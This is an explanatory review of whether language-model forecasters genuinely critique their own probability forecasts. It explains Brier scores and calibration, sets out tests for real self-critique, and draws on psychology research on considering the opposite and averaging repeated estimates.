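# Do language model forecasters genuinely critique their own predictions?

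## What counts as genuine self-critique in a forecast

A probability forecast for a yes-or-no question about the future gives the chance, from 0% to 100%, that the answer will be yes. Once the deadline has passed, anyone can compare the forecast with what happened. Weather services have long made forecasts this way, and so do competitors in online forecasting tournaments. Since about 2022, researchers have also put such questions to language models, which generate text one word (or piece of a word) at a time and run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

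Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) print a typical case in full in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. The question is whether Russian and Ukrainian representatives will sign a formal ceasefire agreement before 1 March 2026. The model receives the question, the date from which it is forecasting (3 December 2025), the rules for settling the answer, which exclude informal understandings, and summaries of ten news articles from the preceding two weeks. It is instructed to treat established facts as true, weigh other people's predictions as evidence, and finish with a number between 0 and 1. The model writes out some reasoning, then the number. It picks its words partly at random, so a second run on the same question can end in a different number.

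The simplest way to get the probability is to take the number the model writes. Researchers can also calculate one from the probabilities the model assigns to each word it might write next. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) uses both methods. Its calculated figure averages the probabilities of the words in the model's answer, so it measures how sure the model was of its own text and may differ from the written number.

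Self-critique is a forecaster's attempt to find what is wrong with its own forecast, followed by a chance to revise it. Prompting a model to do this takes only a few more lines of instruction. For *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) wrote 37 variations on a plain request for a percentage. In the self-critique version, they told the model to explain its reasoning, to "review your response to identify any potential errors or omissions", and to give a corrected answer. In a milder version they asked it to reflect on whether it had overlooked anything, and in another they warned it to be cautious of overconfidence. A model can always respond to such an instruction with something that looks like an objection, whether or not the objection affects its second forecast. Studying that effect requires a way to score forecasts.

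### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, averaged over all questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Always answering 50% scores 0.25 (Forecasting Research Institute, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, 2025). On the institute's leaderboard in October 2025, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) scored 0.081 and the best model at the time, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, after an adjustment for question difficulty.

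Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 80% scores −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if the event happens and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if it does not. Confident errors get the worst scores. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 99% scores 4.61, nearly three times as much as 80%, while the Brier score rises only from 0.64 to 0.98. Some papers leave out the minus sign, and then higher is better. A forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance gets the best expected score under both rules by answering 80%.

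Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Out of ten events forecast at 80%, eight should happen; if only six do, the forecaster is 20 points overconfident at that level. A well-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a conclave of 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope and is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred does. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. Her calibration is worse, because one of her five 10% forecasts, or 20%, came true. But she knew more about who was likely to be chosen, and her Brier score is better, at 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better).

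### Three critiques of one forecast

Suppose a model is asked whether a court will rule on a disputed merger by 30 June. It finds that courts ruled in time in four out of five comparable cases, and answers 80%. If it is then told to argue against this forecast, it might give any of the following responses.

- Critique A: legal proceedings are hard to predict and uncertainties remain. The forecast goes to 75%.
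- Critique B: the court's calendar puts the deciding hearing on 8 July, after the deadline. The forecast goes to 55%.
- Critique C: the companies may ask for a postponement. The forecast stays at 80%.

Critique A is a restatement, meaning a critique that repeats the original reasoning or names only generic uncertainty. The same sentence would fit any lawsuit and most elections. The forecast changed, but the critique gives no reason to lower it, because the unpredictability of courts was already the reason for answering 80% and not 100%.

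The hearing date in Critique B is a counterconsideration, meaning a specific fact or argument against the forecast that the original reasoning had not used. A forecaster can raise a real objection and still revise by the wrong amount. Here, 55% is arguably still too high, because it would be odd to expect the judge, more often than not, to rule on the papers alone or bring the hearing forward.

Critique C also includes a specific point that the written reasoning left out. But the 80% came from a record of past cases, in which some of the courts that missed their deadlines did so because a party had asked for a postponement. The forecast already accounted for the point, and lowering it again would count the point twice, so staying at 80% was correct. However, a model that ignored its own objection would also produce a new point and an unchanged number, so whether the forecast changed is not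 enough to show whether a critique was genuine.

### Five tests

It takes several questions to sort these cases out, and a critique can pass some of them and fail others.

1. Does the critique contain anything new?
2. Does the probability move?
3. Is the direction of the movement unpredictable beforehand?
4. Does the forecast depend on the stated reason?
5. Does accuracy improve?

A reader can check for newness by comparing the critique with the initial reasoning and looking for a fact or argument that was not there. B and C pass this test, and A fails. A model could pass easily, however, by inventing a hearing date, which would be as new and as specific as a real one.

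Movement is the difference between a first forecast and a revised one, so measuring it requires a first number. The self-critique instruction that Schoenegger and colleagues used asks for the reasoning, the review and the revised answer in a single reply, and the model need not give a figure before the end. Such an experiment can instead compare the final number with the answer to a plain request on the same question. But if a model's answers to that question vary by five points between runs even without a critique, a shift from 80% to 75% may only reflect that variation.

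For the test of direction, researchers can check whether a model's first answers predict which way it revises them. Over many questions they should not, because a forecaster who knows in advance that criticism will take it from 80% to 75% should not have answered 80%. A request for counterarguments produces them whatever the first number was, so their appearance alone is no reason to change the forecast. Critique A fails the test if it turns every 80% into 75%. Critique B does better because a look at the calendar could equally have turned up a hearing on 10 June, which should have raised the forecast. A search for objections that finds none is itself a small reason for more confidence.

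To test whether a forecast depends on its stated reason, an experimenter might change the hearing date in the material and see whether the 55% changes too. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) instead tests whether the sub-questions a model names are the ones its own forecasts differ on.

Users of forecasts ultimately care about accuracy, which no single outcome can establish. If the judge unexpectedly rules on 27 June, the original 80% forecast gets a better score (0.04) than the better-informed 55% (0.20). Showing that the objections improved accuracy requires an average over many questions, and even then a better average may have another cause.

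### Why better accuracy is not enough

If a model's 90% forecasts come true 70% of the time, its expected Brier score on those questions is 0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25, the same as answering 50% to every question. Moving all of those forecasts to 80%, without looking at the questions, changes the expected score to 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.22, which is better because lower Brier scores mean greater accuracy. This improvement requires no argument about any forecast. If the model had written "uncertainties remain" under each forecast before moving it, the improvement would have been the same, but a reader might have wrongly credited it to that sentence.

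If a forecaster gives the same probability p to every question in a group, and a share q of them resolve yes, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Shrinking the forecasts uniformly changes only the second term. In the example, that term falls from 0.04 to 0.01, and even a perfect correction, to 70%, would leave a score of 0.21. To score below 0.21, the forecaster has to distinguish the more likely events from the less likely ones. If its critiques separate the questions into one half where the event happens 90% of the time and another where it happens 50% of the time, and it forecasts 90% and 50% accordingly, the expected score falls to 0.17.

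Studies have found overconfidence of roughly this size in practice. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that closed in October and November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 made 20 forecasts above 90%, averaging 95%, and 14 of those events (70%) happened. It also made 36 forecasts below 10%, averaging 5%, and 19% of those events happened. Twenty forecasts is a small sample (the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 50% to 85%), but moving the forecasts toward 50% would have helped at both extremes. The study's figures for GPT-5.2 look far worse and are probably not comparable. Only one of its 300 numbers was below 50%, yet its yes-or-no answers were right 65% of the time on a set where 60% of the answers were no. Those numbers can hardly be probabilities of yes, and were more likely the model's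 confidence in whichever answer it had picked.

Sometimes the right mechanical correction is to move forecasts away from 50% rather than toward it. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a system that combines ten independent runs, describes forecasts that were too close to 50%. Multiplying the log-odds of each forecast (the logarithm of the chance of yes divided by the chance of no) by √3, which turns 60% into about 67% and 80% into about 92%, lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a survey of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports a gain of 0.016 on yes/no questions from a related correction to tournament bots. The correction required no new thought about any question, yet the gain is close to the whole gap between superforecasters and GPT-4.5 on the Forecasting Research Institute's leaderboard, though the question sets differ.

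An experiment on self-critique needs a comparison group that shifts its forecasts to correct the model's bias without giving reasons. For an overconfident model, this means making them less extreme. The researcher should choose the size of the shift using a separate set of questions, since tuning it on the test questions would give the comparison group an unfair advantage. Examining the order of the forecasts also helps. AUC is the probability that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that did not, so it depends only on that order. Moving every 90% to 80% and every 80% to 75% preserves the order and leaves AUC unchanged, while an objection that applies to only some questions can change both.

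Reordering may also come from averaging several runs of the same model, which removes some of the random variation and can improve the ordering without any criticism. A second comparison group, with repeated runs and no critique, would control for this. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) shows what such controls can reveal, although it tested revision by a second model. A forecaster built on GPT-5.1 answered groups of logically related questions, such as whether a candidate will win by at least 1% and by at least 5%. A smaller model, trained for the purpose, then read all the probabilities and the reasoning behind them and revised the forecasts. The Brier score on questions from May to July 2026 fell by 9.3%.

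| Change to the original forecasts | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Revision by a model that reads the reasoning | −9.32% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.57% |
| Revision with the reasoning removed | −2.67% |
| Statistical shrinkage | −0.88% |
| Platt scaling (a fitted correction of the log-odds) | +1.68% |

Shrinkage accounts for very little of the 9.3% gain, so the gain was not simply a correction for overconfidence. Averaging ten runs achieves about seven tenths of it. Most of the benefit disappears without the reasoning, which is decent evidence that the written text matters to the revision. But that text also contained the news and other evidence that the forecaster had found in its searches. When Yuan and colleagues removed it, the second model lost the facts along with the arguments, so the 2.67% figure does not show which loss mattered.

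## People who write down reasons against their own answer

Psychologists asked people to argue against their own answers decades before anyone asked language models to. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) investigated why people are overconfident. In earlier studies, people who said they were 90% certain of an answer were right only about 75% of the time. Koriat and colleagues suspected that people look for evidence for the answer they lean towards and neglect evidence against it, rather than simply struggling to express their doubt as a number. If so, writing down the neglected evidence should reduce their overconfidence.

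In their first experiment, 73 paid volunteers answered general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. They chose an answer and gave a probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. After ten questions, they got ten more of similar difficulty, but before answering each one, they had to write down every reason they could find for and against each option and rate each reason's strength from 1 to 7. This took about three minutes a question.

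Among the 68 people who gave usable answers, average confidence fell from 72.0% to 69.7% while the share of correct answers rose from 62.9% to 66.9%. Overconfidence, the gap between the two, shrank from 9.1 points to 2.8. The Brier score improved from 0.246 to 0.209, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

Lowering everyone's confidence by a fixed amount could have produced only the part of this improvement that came from better calibration. Calibration error (the average squared gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers at that level of confidence) fell from 0.022 to 0.005, which accounts for a little under half of the improvement in the Brier score. The rest came from getting more answers right and from better separating the questions people knew from the ones they didn't, but neither gain was statistically significant on its own. So there is good evidence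 that people became less overconfident, but only weak evidence that they thought better about particular questions.

The second experiment separated reasons for an answer from reasons against it. Two hundred new volunteers answered 30 questions without writing reasons. On 30 more, they chose an answer and then wrote the best reason for it, the best reason against it, or one of each.

| What people wrote | People analysed | Overconfidence, without → with reasons | Calibration error, without → with reasons |
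|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against (first experiment) | 68 | 9.1 → 2.8 points | 0.022 → 0.005 |
| One reason for the chosen answer | 66 | 9.8 → 9.4 points | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One reason against the chosen answer | 55 | 7.4 → 5.2 points | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One reason of each kind | 68 | 6.7 → 5.7 points | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Writing a reason for the chosen answer made no measurable difference, presumably because people had already thought of one. Practice and extra effort are therefore unlikely to explain the other results, since these volunteers had the same practice and also had to write something.

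People found it harder to write reasons against their own answers. Eleven of the 66 people in that group wrote only or mostly reasons in favour, so the researchers left them out of the main analysis, though including them did not change the conclusion. Among the remaining 55, calibration error fell significantly. Overconfidence also fell by two points, but that drop could have been chance.

Koriat and colleagues concluded that only contradicting reasons help, which is a little stronger than their numbers support. Calibration error fell by 0.006 both in the group that wrote a reason against their answer and in the group that wrote one of each kind, but only the first group's change was statistically significant. They did find no improvement in a further group of 44 people, who wrote a reason for each option before choosing. They also noticed that when people had to give a reason of each kind,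 the contradicting one was often just a qualification of the supporting one or a doubt about it, which is closer to a restatement than to a reason against the answer.

### Whether the objections themselves mattered

Koriat and colleagues added up the strength ratings of the reasons people gave for each question in the first experiment and compared the totals with the stated probability. Confidence correlated at 0.56 with the total for the chosen answer and at 0.37 with the total against the rejected answer. For reasons that contradicted the choice, the correlations were 0.03 and 0.00. People who had written a strong objection were, on average, as confident as those who had written a weak one or none.

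Writing down contradicting reasons has been found to improve calibration. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to write objections lowers confidence in general, while differences in confidence from one question to the next still follow the supporting evidence. If that is right, much of the improvement came from a uniform drop in confidence that a formula could also make, and the content of the objections had little to do with it.

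The correlations may understate any effect of strong objections, which were probably rare for chosen answers. People had listed their reasons before choosing, and they tended to choose the option with the better case. Still, this is one of the few experiments in which people rated their own objections before stating their confidence, and it gives no sign that the ratings affected that confidence.

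### Telling people what to look for

Consider-the-opposite is the instruction to think of reasons why one's own judgement might be wrong. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared it with an appeal to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They ran two experiments, with 150 participants according to a catalogue summary. One was about how people judge new evidence on social issues, and the other about how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Some participants were explicitly told to consider the opposite, while others got materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. In both experiments, participants showed less bias with consider-the-opposite than with the appeal to fairness.

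The appeal to fairness put more pressure on people to seem unbiased, so it should have worked at least as well if participants had only been trying to please the experimenter. A better explanation is that it gave them no specific method to follow. Someone who supports a policy and reads a study against it can sincerely try to be fair and still notice only the study's flaws, because those are what come to mind. If she asks herself how she would have judged the same study had it found the opposite, she has something specific to look for. On this account, bias depends mainly on which facts come to mind, and intending to be fair doesn't change which ones do.

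In 1995 Edward Hirt and Keith Markman asked people to explain how one or two outcomes of an event might come about, and then judge how likely various outcomes were. Explaining a second outcome reduced bias even when it was not the opposite of the first, but only if people found it plausible. That fits the retrieval account, since a far-fetched alternative brings few facts to mind.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, applied the idea to anchoring, the pull that a number (the anchor) exerts on a later estimate. In the classic demonstration, a wheel of fortune appeared to pick the number. People who first considered whether African countries made up more or less than 65% of the United Nations then estimated 45% on average, and those who considered 10% estimated 25%. Neither prizes for accuracy nor explicit warnings about the direction of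 the effect remove it. Mussweiler and colleagues argue that a person who considers whether the answer might be 65% recalls facts that fit 65%, and that those facts are still the easiest to recall when the person makes an estimate. If so, asking for reasons the anchor is wrong should bring to mind facts that don't fit it.

They tested this on 60 car mechanics and dealers at their workplaces. A man arrived with a ten-year-old Opel Kadett and asked whether a dent was worth repairing. He told some of the experts that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 German marks, and told others about 5,000. Half of the experts then gave their own estimate. The other half first heard that a friend of his considered the figure too high (or too low) and gave reasons against the figure before making their estimate.

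| Figure the customer mentioned | Average estimate, no arguments | Average estimate after arguing against the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |

The gap between the high and low groups fell by two thirds, from 1,043 marks to 347. But with 15 experts in each group, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to the whole gap. The friend's opinion was also a second hint about the price, pointing in the same direction as the arguments, so some experts may have changed their estimates because of the friend and not because of anything they recalled. Still, experts who found more arguments against the high figure tended to give lower estimates (a correlation of −0.39, just short of significance), which suggests that the arguments had some effect.

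A second experiment left out the friend and used probability forecasts. Thirty-one students at Würzburg estimated the chances that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election and that Oskar Lafontaine would be the opposition's candidate, after comparing each chance with a figure of 20% or 80% that they believed was random. One group listed three arguments for each event, another listed three against, and a third listed none. Listing arguments for an event raised the estimates by about half a standard deviation, and listing arguments against it lowered them by about as much, whichever figure the students had seen. On average, students who saw 80% and then argued against the event gave lower estimates than those who saw 20% and argued for it.

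The experimenters decided which side the students argued, and the students' forecasts moved toward that side, so the two groups moved in opposite directions on the same questions. Nobody could have told from the movement alone whether a forecast had become more accurate, and the same applies to any revision that follows a request for objections. Mussweiler and colleagues accept in a footnote that considering the opposite can distort a judgement that was accurate to begin with. The students' shift also seems to conflict with the finding that writing a supporting reason changes nothing. Perhaps the results differ because the students wrote three arguments instead of one and had not picked a side themselves.

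Three separate research groups found that considering the opposite reduces some bias, with results covering confidence, the evaluation of evidence and anchoring. Their agreement is some evidence that the effect is real. But all of these studies were done before researchers began registering their plans in advance, and most had small samples, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

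### When objections are hard to find

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) reported in *When Debiasing Backfires* that listing many objections can be less effective than listing a few. They studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once the outcome is known, that it was likely all along. Students read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some learned that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had. They then listed either two or ten ways the other side could have won.

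In the first experiment, 56 students estimated the losing side's chances. Those who did not know the outcome gave it 55% on average. Those who knew the outcome gave it 45% if they listed two thoughts, but only 24% if they were asked to list ten, although they managed nearly seven each. In the second experiment, 79 students estimated the winning side's chances, including a new group who knew the outcome but listed no thoughts.

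| Group in the second experiment | Average chance given to the winning side |
|---|---|
| Did not know the outcome | 48% |
| Knew the outcome, listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew the outcome, listed two thoughts | 54% |
| Knew the outcome, had to list ten thoughts | 68% |

Listing two ways the losers could have won did not significantly reduce the bias, and listing ten made it worse. Sanna and colleagues attribute this to how hard the task felt. Students who had to find ten ways rated the difficulty at 6 out of 7, against 3 for those who had to find two, and may have concluded that few ways existed. Difficulty in finding objections is some evidence that there are few, but the students would be wrong to overlook that ten of almost anything is hard to list.

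There are strong reasons to doubt the result. Its first author, Lawrence Sanna, left the University of Michigan in 2012 after the psychologist Uri Simonsohn had found "odd statistical patterns" in his work, according to Retraction Watch's *University of Michigan psychologist resigns following concerns by statistical sleuth Simonsohn* (2012). Journals later retracted eight of his papers, including one about the same feeling of ease or difficulty (Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna*). The retractions described there do not include the war experiments. But the supporting studies cannot independently confirm the result, because Sanna was an author on them too. They include *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, in which the backfire disappeared when people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge, and *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight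 bias*, in which contracting the brow muscles had the same effect as listing many thoughts.

The broader theory has been studied more. In the original ease-of-retrieval experiment, from 1991, people asked to recall twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour rated themselves as less assertive than people asked to recall six. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 263 studies and found an average correlation of 0.25 in standard versions of the experiment. Their preferred corrections for journals' tendency to publish positive results reduced this to between 0.16 and 0.19. The feeling of ease explained only a third to a half of the effect.

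Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) disputes even that. Using one main test per study, its reanalysis puts the corrected effect at about 0.02, or −0.02 when large samples get more weight, and the range around each estimate includes zero. Of the published tests, 83% were significant, but the pattern of results suggested that only about 8% would have been if researchers had published everything. Such corrections depend on their assumptions, so new experiments are more informative. A replication of the assertiveness study failed in a nationally representative sample of 1,323 people, as did one with 661 people in Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer's *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context* (2021). In another of their studies, the number of reasons 343 eyewitnesses gave for identifying a suspect made no difference to their confidence.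 Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm's *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning* reports two preregistered experiments with 392 people in total. Recalling many items felt harder than recalling few, but the researchers found no evidence that this affected people's judgements.

None of these researchers repeated the war experiment. Replication Index acknowledges that the effect may be real when people know little about the subject, and few students know much about the Gurkha war. Even so, the backfire effect is not an established finding. Asking people for ten objections may well produce weaker ones than asking for two, but there is little reliable evidence that the difficulty of finding ten makes people more sure of their answer.

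### Assigned and real disagreement

A devil's advocate is a group member assigned to argue against the prevailing view. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups with a member who truly disagreed came up with more and better ideas than groups with a devil's advocate. This was true even when the others knew that the devil's advocate believed what she was arguing. In a related study, there were signs that a devil's advocate led people to think of further arguments for the view they already held.

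One possible reason is that listeners can discount an assigned objection. The devil's advocate would have objected whatever the merits of the plan, so they learn nothing from the fact that she objects, and they can treat answering her as part of the exercise. A colleague who really disagrees has looked at the same problem and reached another conclusion, which is a reason to look again. She may also know something the others do not. Nemeth and colleagues measured the ideas people produced and not the accuracy of their forecasts, so their results do not show that real dissent improves forecasts. But a person told to write objections to her own answer is in much the same position as the devil's advocate, and she is also the person she has to persuade.

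### Knowledge a person has but did not use

The retrieval account implies that asking people for reasons against their answer helps only when they already have contrary evidence in memory and didn't think of it the first time. For example, someone might answer that the Sabines belonged to ancient India because the name sounds foreign to her. When asked for a reason against this answer, she may remember a painting of Roman soldiers carrying off Sabine women, which should change her answer.

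Someone who has never heard of the Sabines can write only that she might be wrong, which she could also write for every other question in the booklet. A person may also search well and find few reasons because her first answer was good. The car experts gave an average of 2.7 arguments against the price of 5,000 marks and only 1.3 against 2,800, which was much closer to what they thought the car was worth.

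Forecasting adds another difficulty, because the forecaster has often never come across the decisive fact. In the earlier example of the disputed merger, the useful objection was that the court had scheduled its hearing for after the deadline. A forecaster asked to argue against her forecast might recall the date if she had read the court's calendar and forgotten it, but if she had never seen the calendar, she would have to look it up.

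## People who make a second estimate or revise a forecast

People can improve an estimate without looking anything up by answering the question a second time and averaging their two answers. In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 255 people eight questions with percentages as answers, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States. Immediately afterward, they asked without warning for a second, different answer to every question. Another 173 people gave their second answers three weeks later. In both groups the second answers were less accurate than the first, but the average of a person's two answers was more accurate than either.

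Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with students in Leuven after publicly registering their plan, and got the same result.

| Experiment | People | Squared error of first answer | Squared error of second answer | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no delay | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Original, three weeks | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 |
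| Replication, no delay | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Replication, three weeks | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 |

In the original study, averaging improved on the first answer by 47 without a delay and by 95 after three weeks. In the replication, the improvements were 48 and 50. Averaging seems to help reliably, but it is less certain that waiting increases the benefit.

### Why the average does better

Suppose two estimates miss the truth by e₁ and e₂. Their average misses it by (e₁ + e₂)/2, and multiplying out the square shows that

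((e₁ + e₂)/2)² = (e₁² + e₂²)/2 − (e₁ − e₂)²/4.

The true value cancels out of e₁ − e₂, leaving the gap between the two estimates. So the squared error of the average equals the mean of the two squared errors minus a quarter of the squared gap. Unless the estimates are identical, averaging them gives a lower expected squared error than picking one at random. But the average beats the first estimate only if the second isn't too much worse. This limited the benefit of waiting in the replication. After three weeks the students' two answers were further apart, but their second answers had also become worse compared with their first, which cancelled almost all of the extra gain from the wider gap.

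The squared error of a probability forecast is called the Brier score. Suppose someone first forecasts 0.9, then thinks again and says 0.5. The average of the two forecasts is 0.7.

| Outcome | Score of 0.9 | Score of 0.5 | Mean of the two scores | Score of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event does not happen | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| The event happens | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Whether or not the event happens, the average forecast scores 0.04 better than the mean of the two scores, which is a quarter of 0.4². But if it happens, staying at 0.9 would have scored much better. Because a yes-or-no outcome counts as 0 or 1, one of the two forecasts is always at least as close to it as the average is. Averaging shows its advantage only over many questions. If events like this one happen less than 80% of the time, 0.7 has a better expected score than 0.9.

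Someone who answered 50% to every question the second time, and then averaged their two answers, would move every forecast halfway to 50%. That alone can improve an overconfident forecaster's score, so an average that beats the first forecast is poor evidence that the person found a good objection to their first answer.

### Assuming the first estimate is wrong

Averaging helps more when the second estimate draws on different knowledge and so has different errors. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) proposed dialectical bootstrapping, a method for producing such an estimate. The first two of its four steps come from consider-the-opposite.

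1. Assume that the first estimate is wrong.
2. Think of a few reasons why, including assumptions that may have been mistaken.
3. Work out what those reasons imply, and whether the first estimate was too high or too low.
4. Make a second estimate from this new point of view.

The final answer is the average of the two estimates. Herzog and Hertwig tested the method on 101 students in Basel, who estimated the dates of 40 historical events. Fifty then followed the four steps, while the other 51 simply estimated again. Averaging reduced the error of the first estimate by 4.1% for students who followed the steps and by 0.3% for those who did not. Averaging a student's first estimate with another student's would have reduced it by 7.1%.

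The two estimates fell on opposite sides of the true date in 13.6% of cases with the four steps, compared with 7.9% without them. When this happens, the errors partly cancel. If an event took place in 1800 and the first guess is 1810, any second guess between 1770 and 1810 brings the average closer to the true date than the first guess was. A second guess on the other side of the true date can therefore be almost three times as far off as the first and still help.

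White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed the same data and found no advantage for the four steps. Herzog and Hertwig had calculated the percentage improvement on each question and taken each student's median. Students who simply estimated again repeated their first answer 20% of the time, and averaging two identical answers gives no improvement. For 29 of these 51 students, the median improvement was exactly zero, even if they had improved on many questions. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging, and found that it fell by 5.1 years in both groups.

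Herzog and Hertwig (2013) accepted in their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, that the advantage depends on the measure. They defended theirs by arguing that reluctance to change an answer is a real psychological fact, and that the four steps are meant to overcome it. The steps clearly did so, since students who followed them repeated their first answer less than 1% of the time. But someone who wanted the dates would care how far off they were, and on that measure thinking of reasons added nothing to a plain second guess.

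Self-critique usually ends with the second answer replacing the first, but the evidence for replacing the first answer is weaker than the evidence for averaging the two. After the four steps, the students' second estimates were 4.5 years closer to the truth than their first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Vul and Pashler's experiment and its replication, the second answers were less accurate than the first.

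### Choosing a direction

The third step of dialectical bootstrapping may even do harm. In *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, Gaertig and Simmons (2021) ran nine preregistered experiments with 8,465 people in total. Participants made a guess, saw it again, and had to give a different one. Before giving the second guess, some had to say whether their first was too high or too low. Most of the questions were about other people's preferences and habits, but in one experiment participants predicted the winners and winning margins of eight upcoming basketball games.

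Having to choose a direction made people more likely to make a second prediction that was more extreme than their first. In the basketball experiment, 44% of second predictions from people who had to choose gave the same team a bigger win, compared with 30% from people who just guessed again. Gaertig and Simmons measured accuracy against the margin implied by betting markets, which is less subject to luck than the result of a game. The second prediction moved towards that margin 57% of the time when people had to choose a direction and 64% of the time when they did not.

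People who just guess again tend to move back towards the middle of the scale, as expected if an extreme first guess is partly due to chance. Gaertig and Simmons think that the question about direction makes people treat their first guess as a starting point. Someone who has predicted a win by six points may then recall her general impression that the team is strong and decide that six is too low. About three quarters of the first guesses were already too extreme, so going further usually made them worse. The question about direction did help when the true answer was extreme, as with the percentage of participants who had a television, which was 95%.

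These participants did not have to give reasons, so the experiments don't fully test dialectical bootstrapping, but they do show that asking people to correct a guess can make it more extreme. The benefit of a deliberately different second estimate also depends on how good the first one was. In three preregistered experiments with 2,884 people, answering from the perspective of someone who disagrees helped on difficult questions and hurt on easier ones.

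### The bias that a person's guesses share

All of a person's guesses about a question draw on the same memory. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, measured how much this matters using nearly 1.2 million guesses from a Dutch casino chain's competitions. Visitors guessed the number of objects in a large transparent container for a prize of €100,000, and many entered more than once. The average of a player's first two guesses had a squared error 14% to 21% lower than the first guess alone, depending on the year.

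Averaging more guesses by the same player soon stopped helping. In the study's model, each guess contains an error that everyone shares, a personal bias present in all of that player's guesses, and random noise. Averaging one person's guesses reduces only the noise, while averaging across people also reduces the personal biases. If the noise has variance σ² and the personal biases have variance τ², the average of unlimited guesses by one person is as accurate as the average of single guesses by 1 + σ²/τ² people. Leaving aside what players learned between guesses, τ² was about twice σ², which makes that number about one and a half.

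Averaging two guesses seemed to help more when more time passed between them. Compared with the average error of the two guesses, averaging reduced the squared error by 16% to 18% when players entered both guesses together and by about 30% when more than five weeks separated them. This supports Vul and Pashler's original finding, but the players chose when to guess again, and those who came back weeks later may have differed in other ways.

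### Reflection before a second forecast

Few experiments have asked people to forecast real events, reflect without new information, and forecast again. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) describes one. In April 2019, 96 people in Spain estimated the chances of three events in the next 30 days: Theresa May calling an election, Coca-Cola's chief executive announcing a marijuana-based drink, and Rafael Nadal playing in a hard-court competition. For each event, they then estimated how likely success would have to be for the person to go ahead, and how likely success actually was. Finally, they forecast the three events again.

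About 30% of the first forecasts conflicted with participants' answers to the extra questions that followed. For example, someone might forecast that May would probably call an election, then answer that she would do so only with a 70% chance of winning and that her chance was 40%. Even so, 69% of participants did not change their forecasts, and revision resolved only about 13% of the conflicts.

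When people changed a forecast, their Brier score improved by 0.05 on average. This is a large gain, but better thinking may not explain it. People chose whether to change their forecasts, and there was no comparison group that simply answered twice. All 96 people were also forecasting the same three outcomes, so if the events didn't happen, a general drift towards "no" would have improved the scores without any new insight. The exercise also broke the question into parts and did not ask for objections.

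Gomez and colleagues also used four formulas to calculate forecasts from the intermediate answers, and three of the formulas beat the participants' own first forecasts. One of the three cannot produce a probability below 27% or above 73%, so at least some of its advantage probably came from avoiding extreme forecasts.

### Training, updating and written reasons in tournaments

The Good Judgment Project, a research programme that recruited thousands of volunteer forecasters, provides much more data. It competed in a series of tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015, and it identified the first superforecasters. The project randomly assigned some participants to a short training module. In 2016 Welton Chang and colleagues reported that, over four years, forecasters who took the training, which lasted less than an hour, had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than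 those of untrained forecasters.

Forecasters were randomly assigned to the training, so it very likely caused the improvement. But the training taught several habits together, including starting from how often similar events have happened, updating on news and considering other perspectives. So the comparison with untrained forecasters can't show how much of the gain, if any, came from people questioning their own forecasts.

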